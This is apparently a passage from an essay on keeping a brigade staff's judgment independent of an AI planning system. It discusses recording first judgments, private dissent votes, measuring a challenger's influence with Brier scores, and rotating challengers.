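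Answering first does not reliably protect people from bad advice. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment answered before receiving advice, and some still changed their answers to follow wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used this kind of two-step procedure, so much of what researchers know about overreliance comes from people who had already formed a view.

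The two-step procedure is so common because it shows when officers rely on the machine. If an officer records a choice, sees the machine's ranking and then switches, the brigade knows the machine changed the officer's mind. After a year, the brigade can count the switches and check some of them against what happened. Without the first record, it can't tell an officer who agrees with the machine from one who never thought about the plan.

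What people are asked to decide may matter as much as when they decide it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. In early trial sessions with only a handful of people, participants judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and allowed five minutes per claim. A commander, however, might want people to judge the evidence for themselves, and may get more independent thinking by asking "Will the allies hold the pass?" than by asking "Do you accept plan one?"

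In the main experiment, the 208 participants could open the evidence on the same screen, and most named it as their most useful source of information. In an earlier study that linked to outside sources, people clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The brigade's system should therefore show the intelligence reports beside the ranking.

The staff could also rank the machine's three plans before seeing its ranking. This takes only a few minutes, but it can't reveal a better plan that the machine left out. To find one, someone has to sketch a plan before seeing the machine's list. If one officer spends 20 minutes on this for each of 100 plans a year, it takes about 33 hours and keeps up a skill that the staff would otherwise lose. If six officers do it, it takes 200 hours, which many brigades would refuse to spend.

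Officers can easily defeat the procedure by glancing at the machine's ranking first or by writing something so vague that it fits any plan. An officer who expects to look foolish for disagreeing with the machine will try to guess its answer. The system should lock the ranking until the officers have submitted their views, and their superiors should not treat disagreement as an error.

### Private votes

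First judgments also help find real dissenters. Before the discussion, each officer in the brigade would privately write down a preferred plan and an estimate of the chance that the allied unit will hold the pass. The answers would show whether the officers disagree, since a brigade can't build disagreement into its staff as the airline experimenters did with their groups.

The number of dissenters is informative because each of them, unlike a devil's advocate, was free to agree. Suppose 3 percent of plans are seriously flawed, and each of six officers independently objects to 60 percent of flawed plans and 10 percent of sound ones. If exactly one officer objects, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, because the other five found nothing wrong. If two object, the chance is about 4 percent, and if three object, it is about 37 percent.

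Real officers have all read the same briefing, so their judgments aren't independent, and the silence of the other five is weaker evidence than this. One officer may also be the only person who knows about the weak bridge. The commander should ask for the reasons behind even a single dissenting vote. If nobody dissents, the commander knows that any opposition will have to come from an assigned advocate.

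In a staff of six, the others may guess who dissented even in an anonymous vote. The assigned challenger could present the dissenter's reasons without naming anyone, but then the dissenter couldn't openly defend them, a problem the Korean relay also had. A better arrangement is to announce the tally and let the dissenter choose whether to speak. None of the experiments described here tested private votes in a working staff over months or years, so nobody knows how long people would keep voting honestly.

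### Counting what objections change

Even an excellent objection is useless if it never affects a decision, so the brigade also needs to record how challenges influence the commander. Before hearing the challenge, the commander would note which plan looks best. Afterward, someone would record whether the commander chose another plan, delayed the order, added a safeguard or changed nothing.

The record should include safeguards because even a working challenge seldom reverses a decision. A year without reversals is therefore weak evidence that the challenge is failing. A year in which 100 objections also produced no safeguards, delays or adjustments would be much more worrying.

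Everyone involved can manipulate the count. Planners can leave an obvious mistake in a draft for the challenger to find. The challenger can ask for trivial changes, and the commander can grant them to look open-minded. An outsider could limit this by judging how much each change mattered, for example whether it moved troops or only altered a sentence. Headquarters should also avoid setting a target, because a challenger who needs five changes a year will find them whether or not the plans need changing.

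Influence can be harmful if the objections are wrong, so the brigade should also check the objections against later events. The challenger and the planners would each give a probability for the same event, such as the allied unit leaving within two days. Each forecast would then get a *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

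Suppose the challenger gives 20 such warnings a 30 percent chance each, the planners give them 5 percent, and six come true. The challenger's average score is 0.21, which is better than the planners' score of about 0.27. Most of the warnings did not come true, but the commander would still have done better to use the challenger's probabilities.

Checking forecasts against what happened works best for events that the decision doesn't affect. If a commander sends a column around a valley, nobody will learn whether the enemy would have trapped it there, but people can still check a forecast that the allies would leave. Forecasters who choose their own questions can pick easy ones, so a third party should choose them.

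None of these records shows what would have happened without the challenge. An army could find out by randomly exempting some low-risk plans and telling their planners at the start, so that the comparison includes any extra care planners take when they expect a challenge. If the challenge cut the rate of serious flaws from 3 to 1.5 percent, the army would need about 1,500 plans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Thirty brigades together could produce that many plans in a year.

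### Rotating the challenger

If the records show that a challenger has lost influence, the obvious response is to appoint someone else. A new person brings different objections, which the commander hasn't yet learned to ignore. Under a related rule, TSA's headquarters testers may not return to the same airport within a set period, because screeners were more likely to recognize returning testers.

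But that rule protects a secret, and a staff challenger has none. A challenger needs to know the planning system, the intelligence sources and the people who control access to both. If learning this takes ten plans and the role changes hands every month, after about eight plans, the brigade will never have a competent challenger. On a two-year posting with 200 plans, learning would take only 5 percent of the time. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit also depended on the trust of the intelligence chief, which takes time to build.

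Rotation is also an easy way for an organization to get rid of an effective critic without appearing to. A fixed term would make this harder, because superiors would need a reason to end it early.

No study described here compares rotating challengers with permanent ones. A reasonable compromise would be to keep two experienced officers for staggered two-year terms and have them swap roles every few weeks, with one challenging the machine's plans while the other writes plans without its help. Airport screeners rotate far more often, changing positions at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes. Swapping would give each officer a rest from objecting and practice in the work they are supposed to judge.
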